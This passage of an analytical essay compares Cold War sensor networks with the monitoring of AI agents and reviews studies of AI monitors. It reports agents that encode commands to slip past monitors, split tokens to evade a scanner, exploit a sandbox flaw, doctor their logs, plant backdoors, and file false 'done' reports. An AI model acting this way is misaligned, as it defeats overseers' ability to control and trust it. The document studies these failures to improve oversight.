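In fact, they probably would not have. Rule (2012), a former SOSUS analyst, explains in *Faulty Intelligence Nearly "Sank" SOSUS During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the first station opened eight years before anyone had an accurate description of how Soviet diesel submarines would sound on patrol. Almost all the reference recordings came from submarines on the surface with two propellers turning. Submarines sounded quite different on long patrols, when they ran just below the surface, drawing air through a mast called a snorkel and using one propeller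 to save fuel. Navy schools were also still teaching analysts to listen for the wrong kind of engine.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, other intelligence confirmed that Soviet submarines were west of Bermuda, but SOSUS had not found them. A naval blockade then reduced merchant traffic, and in the quieter sea analysts noticed sounds that matched nothing in their library of reference sounds. An aircraft crew investigated one of them, saw a snorkel mast and recorded the same sound with a floating sensor. The office responsible for final analysis doubted the SOSUS recordings until it received the crew's evidence. In 1963 and 1964, a Norwegian station supplied more than 20 further detections, which explained why the reference sounds had been so misleading.

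Rule thinks probably no Soviet diesel submarines came within range until the mid-to-late 1950s. The network may therefore have had none to detect in its first years, but the lack of detections just before the crisis was little evidence that submarines were absent. Nothing in the network's output distinguished the two periods. When the Navy reviewed the surviving records in 1965, it found only one valid detection of a Soviet diesel submarine from before October 1962.

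A central office could also overrule an analyst who was right. In July 1962, the station in Barbados reported a Soviet nuclear submarine about 3,000 nautical miles away. The evaluation centre in Norfolk accepted the report, but the office in New York that made the final assessment attributed the sound to an American oil tanker. In 1964, someone at the Office of Naval Intelligence came across a British submarine's patrol report that described the Soviet vessel in the right area on the same day. Howard and Merrill both list the Barbados detection as a SOSUS first without mentioning that the Navy had rejected it for almost two years.

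### Quieter submarines and the Walker spy ring

SOSUS depended on Soviet submarines being loud, and the Navy expected them to become quieter sooner than they did. An analyst quoted by Howard said the technical community had predicted that the Delta, a missile submarine, would be much quieter, and lost a lot of credibility when it turned out to be as noisy as earlier submarines. The quieter Victor III followed in 1978, and in the mid-1980s the Akula was quiet enough to evade SOSUS.

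The Delta submarine posed a different problem. Its missiles could reach the United States from Arctic waters near the Soviet coast, so it no longer had to cross the lines of hydrophones further south. The arrays worked as well as before, but the most dangerous submarines could stay out of their range.

Meanwhile, John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, was selling secrets to the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*, his spy ring enabled the Soviet Union to decipher secure Navy communications from 1967 to 1984. USNI News (2014) reports that the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, concluded that the ring had also given Moscow access to sensor data. Howard says leaked SOSUS information led directly to quieter Soviet submarines, while Merrill says only that Soviet knowledge of the network's success contributed.

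Merrill's version seems safer. The leak began early enough to have influenced the Victor III, but Soviet designers had other reasons to make submarines quieter, and the United States had launched a quiet nuclear submarine by about 1960. Soviet shipyards also obtained foreign machine tools that helped them make quieter propellers. Whatever the leak's effect, the Navy relied on SOSUS for some 17 years without knowing that the Soviets were reading its messages.

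The Navy adapted by towing hydrophones behind ships, which could go where the fixed arrays could not. It also reversed the usual flow of information by having ships that had found a submarine tell the shore stations what to look for. The operators there then searched their own data again for the same vessel.

The combined fixed and towed network had about 4,000 staff in the late 1980s, according to DOSITS's *The Cold War*, a history on an educational website about underwater sound. After the Cold War, the Navy moved most of the original arrays to other shore sites or to central processing facilities so it could close stations. The SOSUS budget was $335 million in 1991 and an estimated $60 million in 1995, according to Merrill.

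### Igloo White and the truck count

From 1968 to 1973, the United States used electronic sensors to find North Vietnamese convoys on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads and paths through southern Laos. This operation, Igloo White, was an early large-scale use of unattended ground sensors, which are small devices that detect nearby movement without an operator present. Aircraft dropped acoustic sensors that hung in the vegetation and seismic sensors that stuck in the ground and picked up vibrations. Another aircraft relayed the sensors' radio signals to a computing centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand.

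Thunder, wind, animals and falling bombs could all set off a sensor, so a single signal meant little. The centre looked for patterns across strings of sensors placed along a road. If sensors one kilometre apart fired in order at two-minute intervals, something was probably moving along the road at 30 kilometres an hour, and the centre could predict where aircraft might intercept it. Thunder would set off most of the string at about the same time. The North Vietnamese reportedly used decoys such as recordings of truck engines, which could set off an acoustic sensor but would not shake the ground like a convoy.

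The sensors helped aircraft find trucks, but the aircrews reported how many they had hit. The Air Force's wartime history programme, Project CHECO, assessed the 1970–71 campaign in a once-secret report that a veterans' website posted in 2020. By the aircrews' claims, the campaign did more damage than any earlier one in Laos. But the claims were out of proportion to the estimated number of trucks entering Laos and to how many replacements North Vietnam had requested from its allies.

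Near the end of the campaign, the Air Force discovered that the criteria for counting a truck as destroyed or damaged by an AC-130 gunship had been too lenient. Even after analysts applied stricter criteria to the whole campaign, the total exceeded North Vietnam's estimated truck inventory. This was possible in principle, because crews could hit a repaired truck again and new trucks kept arriving. Project CHECO said that the estimates of inventory, replacements and entries might all be much too low. But all three would have had to be wrong in the same direction, so inflated claims are the more likely explanation.

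The Air Force also estimated throughput, the quantity of supplies that got past the bombing. South Vietnamese troops invaded the area in February and March 1971, which provided a check on the Air Force's estimates from the ground. Much of the road network turned out to be invisible from the air, and the North Vietnamese were using unmonitored routes more than the Air Force had expected. They also moved supplies by water and without motor vehicles. Activity near the border suggested larger stockpiles than the low throughput estimates implied.

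These errors all made the campaign look better. Counting a surviving truck as destroyed raised the reported losses, and missing a truck lowered the estimated throughput. More sensors on the same roads would not have corrected either figure. The Air Force needed to know how many supplies reached their destination. In June 1971, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that enough had arrived to meet the enemy's minimum needs and support isolated offensives, but not several sustained ones at once.

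Project CHECO still considered this campaign more effective than earlier ones. That comparison would be fair if crews had always exaggerated by the same proportion, but not if the gunships with lenient criteria made a growing share of the claims. The Air Force's official history, *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), concludes that the bombing campaigns only inconvenienced the North Vietnamese. Nalty blames the jungle, the enemy's resilience, the limits of the technology and a lack of information about the trail. North Vietnam launched a major invasion of the South in March 1972.

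Later ground sensors made individual alarms easier to check. In one US Army design, a motion detector could distinguish people from animals, and another unit combined a motion sensor with a camera so that soldiers could see what had triggered the sensor. Such a camera is no help on a road where nobody has placed a sensor.

### The nuclear-test monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear test explosions. It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so or need to take further action. A preparatory commission in Vienna is building its monitoring network anyway and already operates most of it. In 2018, the commission had 278 staff and a budget of $128 million.

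The plan is for 321 stations of four types, each with its own sources of false alarms:

| Sensor | Planned stations | What it measures | Innocent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground | Earthquakes, mine blasts |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean | Undersea volcanoes, surveys for oil and gas |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound in the air | Meteors, storms |
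| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | Reactors, factories that make medical isotopes |

The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. For seismic data, software looks for sudden changes by comparing the signal's average strength over the last second or so with its average over a longer period before, and records a detection when the ratio passes a limit. Scientists know roughly how long seismic waves take to travel from any point on Earth to each station, so the software then looks for a place and time that would explain detections at several stations.

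The centre issues three automatic lists of events. The first appears within hours, and the later lists draw on more data. Unrelated detections sometimes fit a single origin, so the lists contain many events that never occurred. Analysts correct the times and locations, remove false events and add real events the software missed. They have typically removed about half the entries on the last automatic list. Their final bulletin normally includes an event only if at least three of the main seismic stations detected it, a stricter version of the two-sensor rule described earlier.

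Nearly all the events in the bulletin are earthquakes. The centre screens out events that were clearly too deep for anyone to have placed a bomb there. It also compares two kinds of seismic waves, because an explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake that sends equally strong waves through the Earth's interior. The centre gives the data and the bulletin to member states and leaves them to judge whether a country has tested a bomb.

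Scientists also publish estimates of the smallest event the network would probably detect in each part of the world. The designers aimed to detect an explosion of about one kiloton, equivalent to 1,000 tons of conventional explosive, which in hard rock produces a seismic event of roughly magnitude 4 or a little more. In much of the northern hemisphere, the network can probably detect events of about magnitude 3.5. A month without a suspicious event is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody set off a one-kiloton bomb in hard rock there. It is much weaker evidence that nobody set one off in a large underground cavity, which might reduce the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70, enough to make a one-kiloton explosion look like one of about 14 tons.

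North Korea announced six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, which gave scientists a rare chance to check the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network against known explosions. Its seismic stations detected all six, from about magnitude 4.1 in 2006 to 6.1 in 2017. Its radionuclide stations, which can detect radioactive xenon gas that leaks from an underground explosion, did less well. A Canadian station detected xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test. The network found none after the 2009 test, although that explosion was larger. After the 2013 test, a station in Japan detected xenon only after about eight weeks. A seismic record may establish that there was an explosion, but scientists need radioactive material to prove directly that it was nuclear.

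Six detections out of six is limited evidence of the network's reliability, because a network that caught only 61% of such tests would still catch six in a row about 5% of the time (0.61⁶). The tests all took place at one known site and were large enough to detect easily, so they are little evidence that the network could find a small, concealed explosion elsewhere. The many earthquakes it records each year are better evidence that it works, because scientists can compare its bulletin with national earthquake catalogues. If the treaty comes into force, member states will also be able to request inspections at the site of a suspicious event.

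### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Physical sensor networks have an advantage over AI monitoring because the signals they measure vary predictably with their source. A larger explosion shakes the ground harder, and a pump's hum depends on its speed. Engineers can also measure the background noise around a sensor and calculate how strong a signal must be to stand out, so they can state the nuclear-test network's detection limits as a magnitude. An agent's actions have no comparable scale, because an email that leaks a trade secret need not be longer than a harmless one. The closest equivalent is probably the share of planted events of one kind that a monitor catches, and that share may be very different for another kind.

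Software also changes much faster than submarines. The Soviet navy deployed a submarine that could evade SOSUS about 30 years after the network's first station opened. A developer can replace a model or give its agents new tools within months, and the monitor's baseline for normal behaviour may then be out of date. Agents may also be harder to tell apart than submarines, which analysts could sometimes identify individually by sound. A thousand copies of an agent may behave almost identically and be distinguishable only by the identifiers in their logs.

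Most importantly, an AI agent may be able to tamper with its own monitoring. A submarine's crew could stay quiet or avoid the hydrophones, but they could not alter a chart in Norfolk. Even Walker's spy ring, as far as these histories show, passed on information about the network without changing its recordings. But some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to doctor their own logs.

A developer can test its monitoring by running its own model on planted tasks as often as it likes, whereas the US Navy couldn't send a Soviet submarine past its hydrophones for a test.

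Analysts need examples of the behaviour they are looking for, recorded under the conditions in which it will occur. SOSUS analysts had recordings of Soviet submarines, but the submarines were on the surface. A developer that trains its monitor on agents instructed to misbehave could make a similar mistake, because an agent that oversteps while trying to finish an ordinary task may leave a very different record.

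People usually discovered the blind spots in these networks through outside evidence, such as an aircraft's sighting, a British patrol report or a ground invasion. For AI agents, equivalent evidence would include website operators' logs, customers' complaints and searches of old records for newly discovered tricks. The Barbados case suggests that a developer should also keep detections its reviewers have rejected, since later evidence may confirm them.

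Activity also tends to move to places without sensors. Soviet missile submarines and North Vietnamese trucks did this partly to avoid attack, but an AI agent can do it without intending to hide. If a website refuses its request, the agent may try another route, and that route may have no sensor. A developer therefore has to keep looking for new routes, even when the monitors on the old ones work well.

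Igloo White's counting problem applies almost unchanged to AI monitoring. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor blocked 200 harmful actions last year and 500 this year. The monitor may have improved, the agents may have attempted more harm, or the developer may have started counting milder cases. Neither count includes the harmful actions the monitor missed. To find out whether monitoring reduced harm, the developer would have to look for actual damage, for example by checking which files left its systems without permission and which outside accounts its agents had entered.

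## Controlled tests of AI monitors

A controlled test lets a developer count the harmful agent runs its monitor misses, which it cannot do when monitoring ordinary use. The testers collect runs they know to be harmful or harmless, remove anything that would reveal which is which, and have the monitor score each run. They then compare the monitor's flags with their own labels to calculate its recall and false-positive rate. Both figures depend on the labels being right and on the test runs resembling real ones.

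### Where the labels come from

Agents seldom do anything seriously harmful on their own, so testers usually instruct them to. They give an agent an ordinary task, such as scheduling a meeting, and also tell it to forward confidential emails. They delete the second instruction from the record before showing the record to the monitor. A program can then check whether the emails left the mailbox, which is a very reliable way to label whether the agent misbehaved. The test may still be too easy, because testers tend to choose side tasks that are plainly wrong, and an agent following an instruction to steal emails may leave more obvious traces than one that oversteps while trying to finish its work.

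Synthetic runs take fewer resources to produce because a language model writes the entire record, including replies from tools that never ran. Testers can therefore produce thousands of varied cases. However, the monitor may do well on them only because it is similar to the model that wrote them, so the misbehaviour takes forms it readily detects. Testers often have another model check the runs and discard any in which it cannot find the planned misbehaviour. If that model misses the same kinds of misbehaviour as the monitor, this filtering removes the hardest cases and can inflate the monitor's results further. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, reduced this problem by telling the checking model what the agent had planned, so that it only had to confirm that the run contained the planned behaviour.

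People can also read and label real runs, so nobody has to stage the behaviour. But readers miss things; in the log experiment by Dai and colleagues, a panel of people detected only 37% of the altered entries. If both the readers and the monitor miss a harmful action, the missing alert counts as a correct result.

High agreement with human labels can also make a monitor seem better than it is. *AutoRAS* (2026) compared four AI monitors with human labels on 100 runs in which agents worked on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The researchers marked each run for nine types of failure, which gave 900 yes-or-no judgments, and the monitors agreed with 94.9% to 96.6% of them. If the researchers had found a failure in 5% of those judgments, a monitor that never flagged anything would have agreed 95% of the time. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately would be more informative.

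### Planted sabotage seen only through actions

Storf and colleagues tested monitors for scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goal while appearing to cooperate. The monitors were language models with written instructions. They were "black-box" monitors, meaning they read the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the outputs, but not the agent's chain of thought or internal computations.

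The researchers first used two methods to generate 2,000 synthetic runs, half of them harmful. In the first method, a model wrote a whole run at once and revised it until a second model judged it realistic. In the second, one model played the agent and another simulated the computer it was using. The researchers then tried 15 sets of instructions with three models and kept the combinations that did best on these runs.

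The final test used 7,500 runs in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked with real software in sandboxes. In half of the runs, the agent completed a harmful side task, such as adding a backdoor to a cloud system or disabling the logs used for oversight. A program confirmed each success.

The monitors scored every run from 1 to 10. Storf and colleagues measured their performance by average recall across false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect monitor gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.1. The monitors chosen with the two sets of synthetic runs got 0.853 and 0.866, so synthetic examples can evidently prepare a monitor for more realistic runs.

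However, an average over that range is a poor measure of performance at the very low false-positive rates that matter when harm is rare. A monitor that caught no harmful runs at false-positive rates below 1%, and 91% of them at 1% and above, would also score about 0.866. A ten-point scale also limits how low the false-positive rate can be set, because no threshold can be stricter than a score of 10. The scale still works much better than yes-or-no answers, which scored about 0.27 compared with 0.905 for the scale in one comparison on the synthetic runs.

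Revising the instructions helped little. The researchers tried it by hand and with automated tools, but only one attempt clearly beat the best of the original 15 sets. Most of the others made no significant difference or made the monitor worse, apparently because the revised instructions relied on quirks of the synthetic runs. Fine-tuning an open model, Kimi K2.6, did no better than choosing good instructions for it. Even a monitor tuned on 1,000 sandbox runs reached only 0.81, so unrealistic training examples probably don't explain the whole shortfall. Storf and colleagues suspect a broader limit on what a monitor can infer from actions alone.

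The successful monitors often detected needlessly complicated code, or a mismatch between what the agent told the user and what it did. Sometimes the agent revealed its intent by writing a comment about making a change "subtle". The monitors tended to miss agents that openly disclosed a suspicious action but described it as benign, gave a plausible technical reason, or seemed merely too helpful. These misses are worrying because an agent that oversteps to finish its task would probably also seem merely too helpful.

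The test also left out about 49% of the runs in which the agent had received a side task, because the agent didn't complete it. The researchers could not tell whether the agent in these runs had tried and failed or had ignored the instruction. A failed attempt is a valuable early warning in ordinary use, but the published recall doesn't cover failed attempts.

A monitor can also flag the right runs for the wrong reason. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on simulated runs in which users made harmful requests, and included matching cases in which the agent was about to refuse. The monitors flagged a large share of those cases too, evidently reacting in part to the request rather than to anything the agent did. If every harmful run in a test begins with a harmful request, such a monitor will appear to have high recall, but it may be much less useful against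 an agent that misbehaves during an innocent task.

### False claims in real work reports

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report, which may be the only account of the work that anyone reads. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 such reports from developers who had agreed to publish their sessions. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the record of the run, and another verified those judgments. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support.

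These claims often accompanied real work. In another session from the same collection, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the change the user requested had not arrived. The label "unfaithful" doesn't mean the agent intended to deceive anyone.

The researchers also built FaithDetector, a monitor that splits a report into separate claims and compares each with the preceding record. They derived its checklist from 339 claims that agents admitted were false or unsupported after users challenged them. For comparison, they gave the same model, GPT-6 Astra, the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The results cover 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

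| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| False-positive rate | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Precision | 90.9% | 78.8% |

The model was the same in both cases, so how the developer uses a model can matter a great deal. Precision was high partly because false claims were common. The published rates imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims were false. If only 1% had been false, the same detector's precision would have been about 28%.

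Some of the errors are disagreements about standards of proof. One report claimed that installing a package had generated a file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed, whereas Yang and colleagues accepted it as a normal effect of a successful installation. They excluded claims that they could not settle from the records, which probably made the test easier. They also acknowledge that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's output.

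### Rules that flag harmless work

Some tests use rules to label runs. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,400 coding tasks to measure how often agents overstep a task's limits. It defines 11 kinds of misbehaviour, such as changing code that should stay the same, deleting files without being asked, and altering the computer's settings unnecessarily. Programs detect many of these by comparing files before and after the run. An AI judge reads the agent's log to check for four of the 11, including altered settings and excessive use of computing power.

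The benchmark measures agents rather than monitors. Developers could still use its labelled runs to test a monitor, but they would need to look closely at what the labels mean. The paper's summary reports unintended changes to users' input in 50.5% of cases, which matches the result for GPT-5 in one harness on code-writing tasks. On those tasks, the program checks only whether the agent changed the text that describes a function. Another measure counts an agent as misbehaving if it opens files it doesn't need, but also if it fails to open files it does need, which isn't an overstep. Where an AI judge supplied the label, a test of an AI monitor would partly measure whether two models agree.

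*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) shows how much results can change when a person reviews what automated checkers flag. Dhuri, an independent researcher, had four coding agents work on small programs with and without a one-page file of rules, to see whether the file made them safer. His checkers flagged 31 possible bugs in the agents' code. He read all 31 without knowing which version of the experiment each came from, and judged every one to be a false alarm.

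If the code contained no bugs of the kinds Dhuri was looking for, every flag had to be false, however good the checkers were. The result therefore doesn't measure their recall. Dhuri was also the only reader, so nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed. Another of his automated checks searched 807 records for signs that an agent had read the hidden tests used to grade it. All six hits were false. In three of them, the agent had given one of its own tests a similar name.

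Dhuri's other sensor, a gate, needed much less interpretation. He built four boundaries that an agent might cross, such as a service that refused a request while a forbidden alternative was available. In half of the boundary runs, he placed the gate, a simple filter with no AI in it, between the agents and the service to block and log any forbidden request. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate. All five involved the same agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked all 11 of its forbidden requests. Such a log entry is close to proof that the attempt happened, but the gate detects only the routes that somebody has listed as forbidden.

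The same experiment showed a limit of checking an agent's reports against its records. In 11 of 36 steps with the rules file, OpenAI's Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although it failed more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. The tests it had written itself did pass, so a monitor that compared the report with the agent's record would have found apparent support for the claim and would have needed the hidden tests to discover the problem. The case is not entirely clear-cut, because two rules in the file conflicted and the hidden tests followed Dhuri's reading of them.

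### What the chain of thought adds

Storf and colleagues withheld the agent's chain of thought from their monitors because it may be unavailable or misleading. When they included it, detection improved in runs where the agent revealed the side task in its reasoning but left no sign of it in its tool calls.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured a related gap in open-weight models that received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model acknowledged the hint's influence in its reasoning, it left this out of its final answer. For two of the models, the figure was over 90%. The answer mentioned the hint when the reasoning did not in 0.5% of cases. In 11.8%, the model mentioned the hint in neither place, so reading the chain of thought would not have helped. These models were answering questions, and the gap may be smaller for agents, because a forbidden tool call appears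 in the record whatever the agent writes about it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a developer's recent measurements for agents as well as question-answering. OpenAI gave one monitor only the chain of thought, another only the actions and outputs, and a third everything. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as the monitoring model. OpenAI ran them on a test suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025, with some additions. The suite contains three kinds of test:

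- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests ask which steps the model took on a problem that has only a few valid solutions.
- Outcome-property tests ask about something that a program can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score is recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything gets 0, and one that decides by coin flip gets 0.25. A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would get 0.76.

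Labels for intervention tests are uncertain because the tests can show that a hint changed some answers, but not which ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which another developer uses the same suite, describes the procedure. For each problem, the testers collect 30 responses with the change and 30 without, and they keep the problem only if the difference between the two sets is too large to be likely by chance. They set some responses aside for the final scoring, because the ones used to choose the problems would exaggerate the effect.

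*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on a monitor's recall for tests that show roughly how many answers a hint changed but not which ones. For example, suppose a model picks a certain option in 40 of 100 runs without a hint and in 70 of 100 with it. If the hint never pushed the model away from that option, it changed about 30 of the 70 answers. A monitor that flags 50 of those 70 runs has caught at least 10 of the 30 changed answers and perhaps all of them, so its recall could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

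OpenAI found that monitors that could read the chain of thought, with or without the actions, did substantially better than the one that read only actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same result for models that do extra reasoning by passing their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly.

The advantage of monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its actions depends on the behaviour. OpenAI found that highly destructive actions are often incriminating enough on their own. But if a model deliberately does poor work on safety research, its actions may look exactly like an honest failure, and its reasoning may be the only evidence of intent.

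### Declining results for a newer model

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol gave different results depending on what the monitor could read.

| What the monitor read | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

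The decline in the last row matters most in practice, because OpenAI's live monitor reads everything. The drop for chain of thought happened mainly because Astra writes less. It more often left the reasoning empty or nearly empty, or omitted the evidence the monitor needed. In two of the test environments, the gap remained even when the reasoning was equally long. Astra would give what looked like an independent reason for an answer that the testers' intervention had influenced. When Astra got around a rule in a coding test, it often described the trick as ordinary code cleanup, whereas Sol more openly called it a way to bypass the rule.

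When OpenAI prevented the models from reasoning in text, Astra also completed a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. A monitor can examine only a model's actions when the model works without written reasoning.

Some of the improvement for actions alone is real. In two environments, Astra's final answers acknowledged the hint or other influence more often than Sol's did. Elsewhere the higher score is misleading. In one test, both models secretly sent out the same confidential financial figures. Astra scored better because it hid them less well, usually in conspicuous blocks of encoded text, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions.

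A few of the differences rest on very little evidence. OpenAI reported outcome tests with as few as three positive cases, and it attributes one gap in the results for actions alone mostly to two runs that confused the monitor. When its staff reread the cases that the chain-of-thought monitor had missed in the same test, most turned out to be disagreements between the monitor and the grader that supplied the labels. OpenAI did not push Astra to evade monitoring in any of these tests, and a model that tries to do so can reduce recall further.

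The decline is not universal. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma, which drafts and refines many words at once instead of writing them in order, was about as easy to monitor as the corresponding Gemma model, although it wrote less reasoning. The comparison is incomplete because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one public outcome-property test, so the monitor had nothing to detect. Monitoring results for actions can also get worse. In one small looped model, extra loops shortened the final answers, which no longer explained a hint's influence, although the reasoning still did.

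### Rare, unfamiliar and very long runs

Planted tests cannot measure how often agents misbehave naturally, because the testers decide how many harmful runs to include. OpenAI came closer to measuring this with a simulation based on 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had two models, Astra and Sol, each produce a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

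These are counts of flags, and the number of cases the monitor missed is unknown without independent labels. If Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect, some of the apparent improvement could come from the monitor missing more of it. The models may also have behaved unusually because they suspected a test. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models in the original traffic. However, when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

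Most tests are also too small to establish a very low false-positive rate. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* harmless runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3,750 harmless sandbox runs that Storf and colleagues used could at best show a rate below 0.08%. In the earlier example of 10 million runs, the monitor needed a false-positive rate of about 9 in 10 million for half its alerts to be real. Confirming that rate would take more than three million harmless runs with no false alarms.

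A monitor's recall on known kinds of misbehaviour may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Storf and colleagues tested their monitors in new settings, but made sure that every side task in the final test fitted the definition of scheming used for the synthetic runs. FaithDetector's checklist came from false claims that users had already noticed. In both tests the monitor examined one agent's record at a time, and neither test included agents that divided a harmful task among themselves, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

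The tests are also short compared with some real tasks. The synthetic runs in the scheming study had a median of 10 to 12 turns and about 4,500 or 22,000 tokens, depending on the method. The sandbox runs varied more in length, but the researchers had to drop those above 24,000 tokens when they tested Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's simulation replaced only the final turn of each task. An agent that works for several days may take thousands of steps, of which only two or three are harmful. A monitor might have to read such a record in pieces, and a refused request could appear in one piece and the successful workaround in another.

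## Results from monitoring live systems

Monitoring real work can reveal behaviour that testers would not think to plant, but nobody has labelled the runs in advance, so most published results are counts of alerts. The meaning of these counts depends on how much the monitor read and how carefully people checked what it flagged.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published a fairly detailed record of monitoring the coding agents its staff use. Tarre explains in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) that these agents can inspect the code and documentation behind OpenAI's safeguards and, in some cases, try to change the safeguards.

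The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It read the whole conversation, including user and developer messages and the agent's replies, chain of thought, tool calls and tool results. After each session, the monitor assigned a category and a severity level. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Reviewers saw only the sessions that looked problematic, which limited how much of their colleagues' work they read.

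The 30 minutes started when the session ended. If an agent deleted files in the first hour of an eight-hour session, reviewers might not hear about it until more than seven hours later.

OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local setups. If the percentage applies to runs, about 10,000 of every 10 million runs were not monitored. Agents in custom or local setups may also have unusual access.

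Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations, or at most one in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system, so genuine cases were rarer. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

OpenAI concluded that its agents could be too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task. Some encoded their commands to get past monitors, called other copies of the model to bypass a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. After an "access is denied" error, one agent disguised suspicious content and split a program into small steps so that no step looked alarming. It later switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this behavior. After it rewrote the instructions,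 similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

The record did not always show why an agent had misbehaved. In one case, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with instructions to delete the sender's access keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. A reader of the announcement thought the agent was trying to make the messages stop.

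OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged every case that employees reported independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real use. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several respects.

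### Models that monitor their own kind

A reader asked one of the monitor's developers whether a scheming model would decide not to report another OpenAI model. The reader added that developers monitor AI systems because they do not trust the systems.

The developer agreed that this was a concern and that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion, but thought that using the most powerful models as monitors was the best choice for now, partly because the main problem was agents' obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. OpenAI also had several monitors, including older models, read each run.

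The argument about the main problem is not very convincing because it rests largely on reports from OpenAI's own models. If those models were colluding, they would probably have reported much the same thing.

Another reader asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The developer replied that an agent would first have to plan such an attack, and the monitor would probably detect the planning in the agent's chain of thought. OpenAI also planned, as a high priority, to test the monitor with its own attacks. The reply about planning was more reassuring in March than it is now, because OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra reveals less in its chain of thought than its predecessor did.

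### From finished sessions to long runs

Reviewing a session after it ends is too late when a model may work alone for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with such a model during limited internal use.

In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then submitted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them later. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

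OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions during a run. It can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the run and decides whether to continue. The delay is much shorter than with the March system. However, the user wants the task finished and may dismiss alerts too readily.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That was partly luck, because one missed command would have ended every process the model had permission to end if it hadn't timed out before running. The replay is also weak evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI built the safeguards in response to these same incidents.

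OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI was still adjusting it to interrupt users less often. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had moved a lot of computing power to new monitoring systems, according to a quotation in the newsletter thezvi.

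### Anthropic's sampling rates

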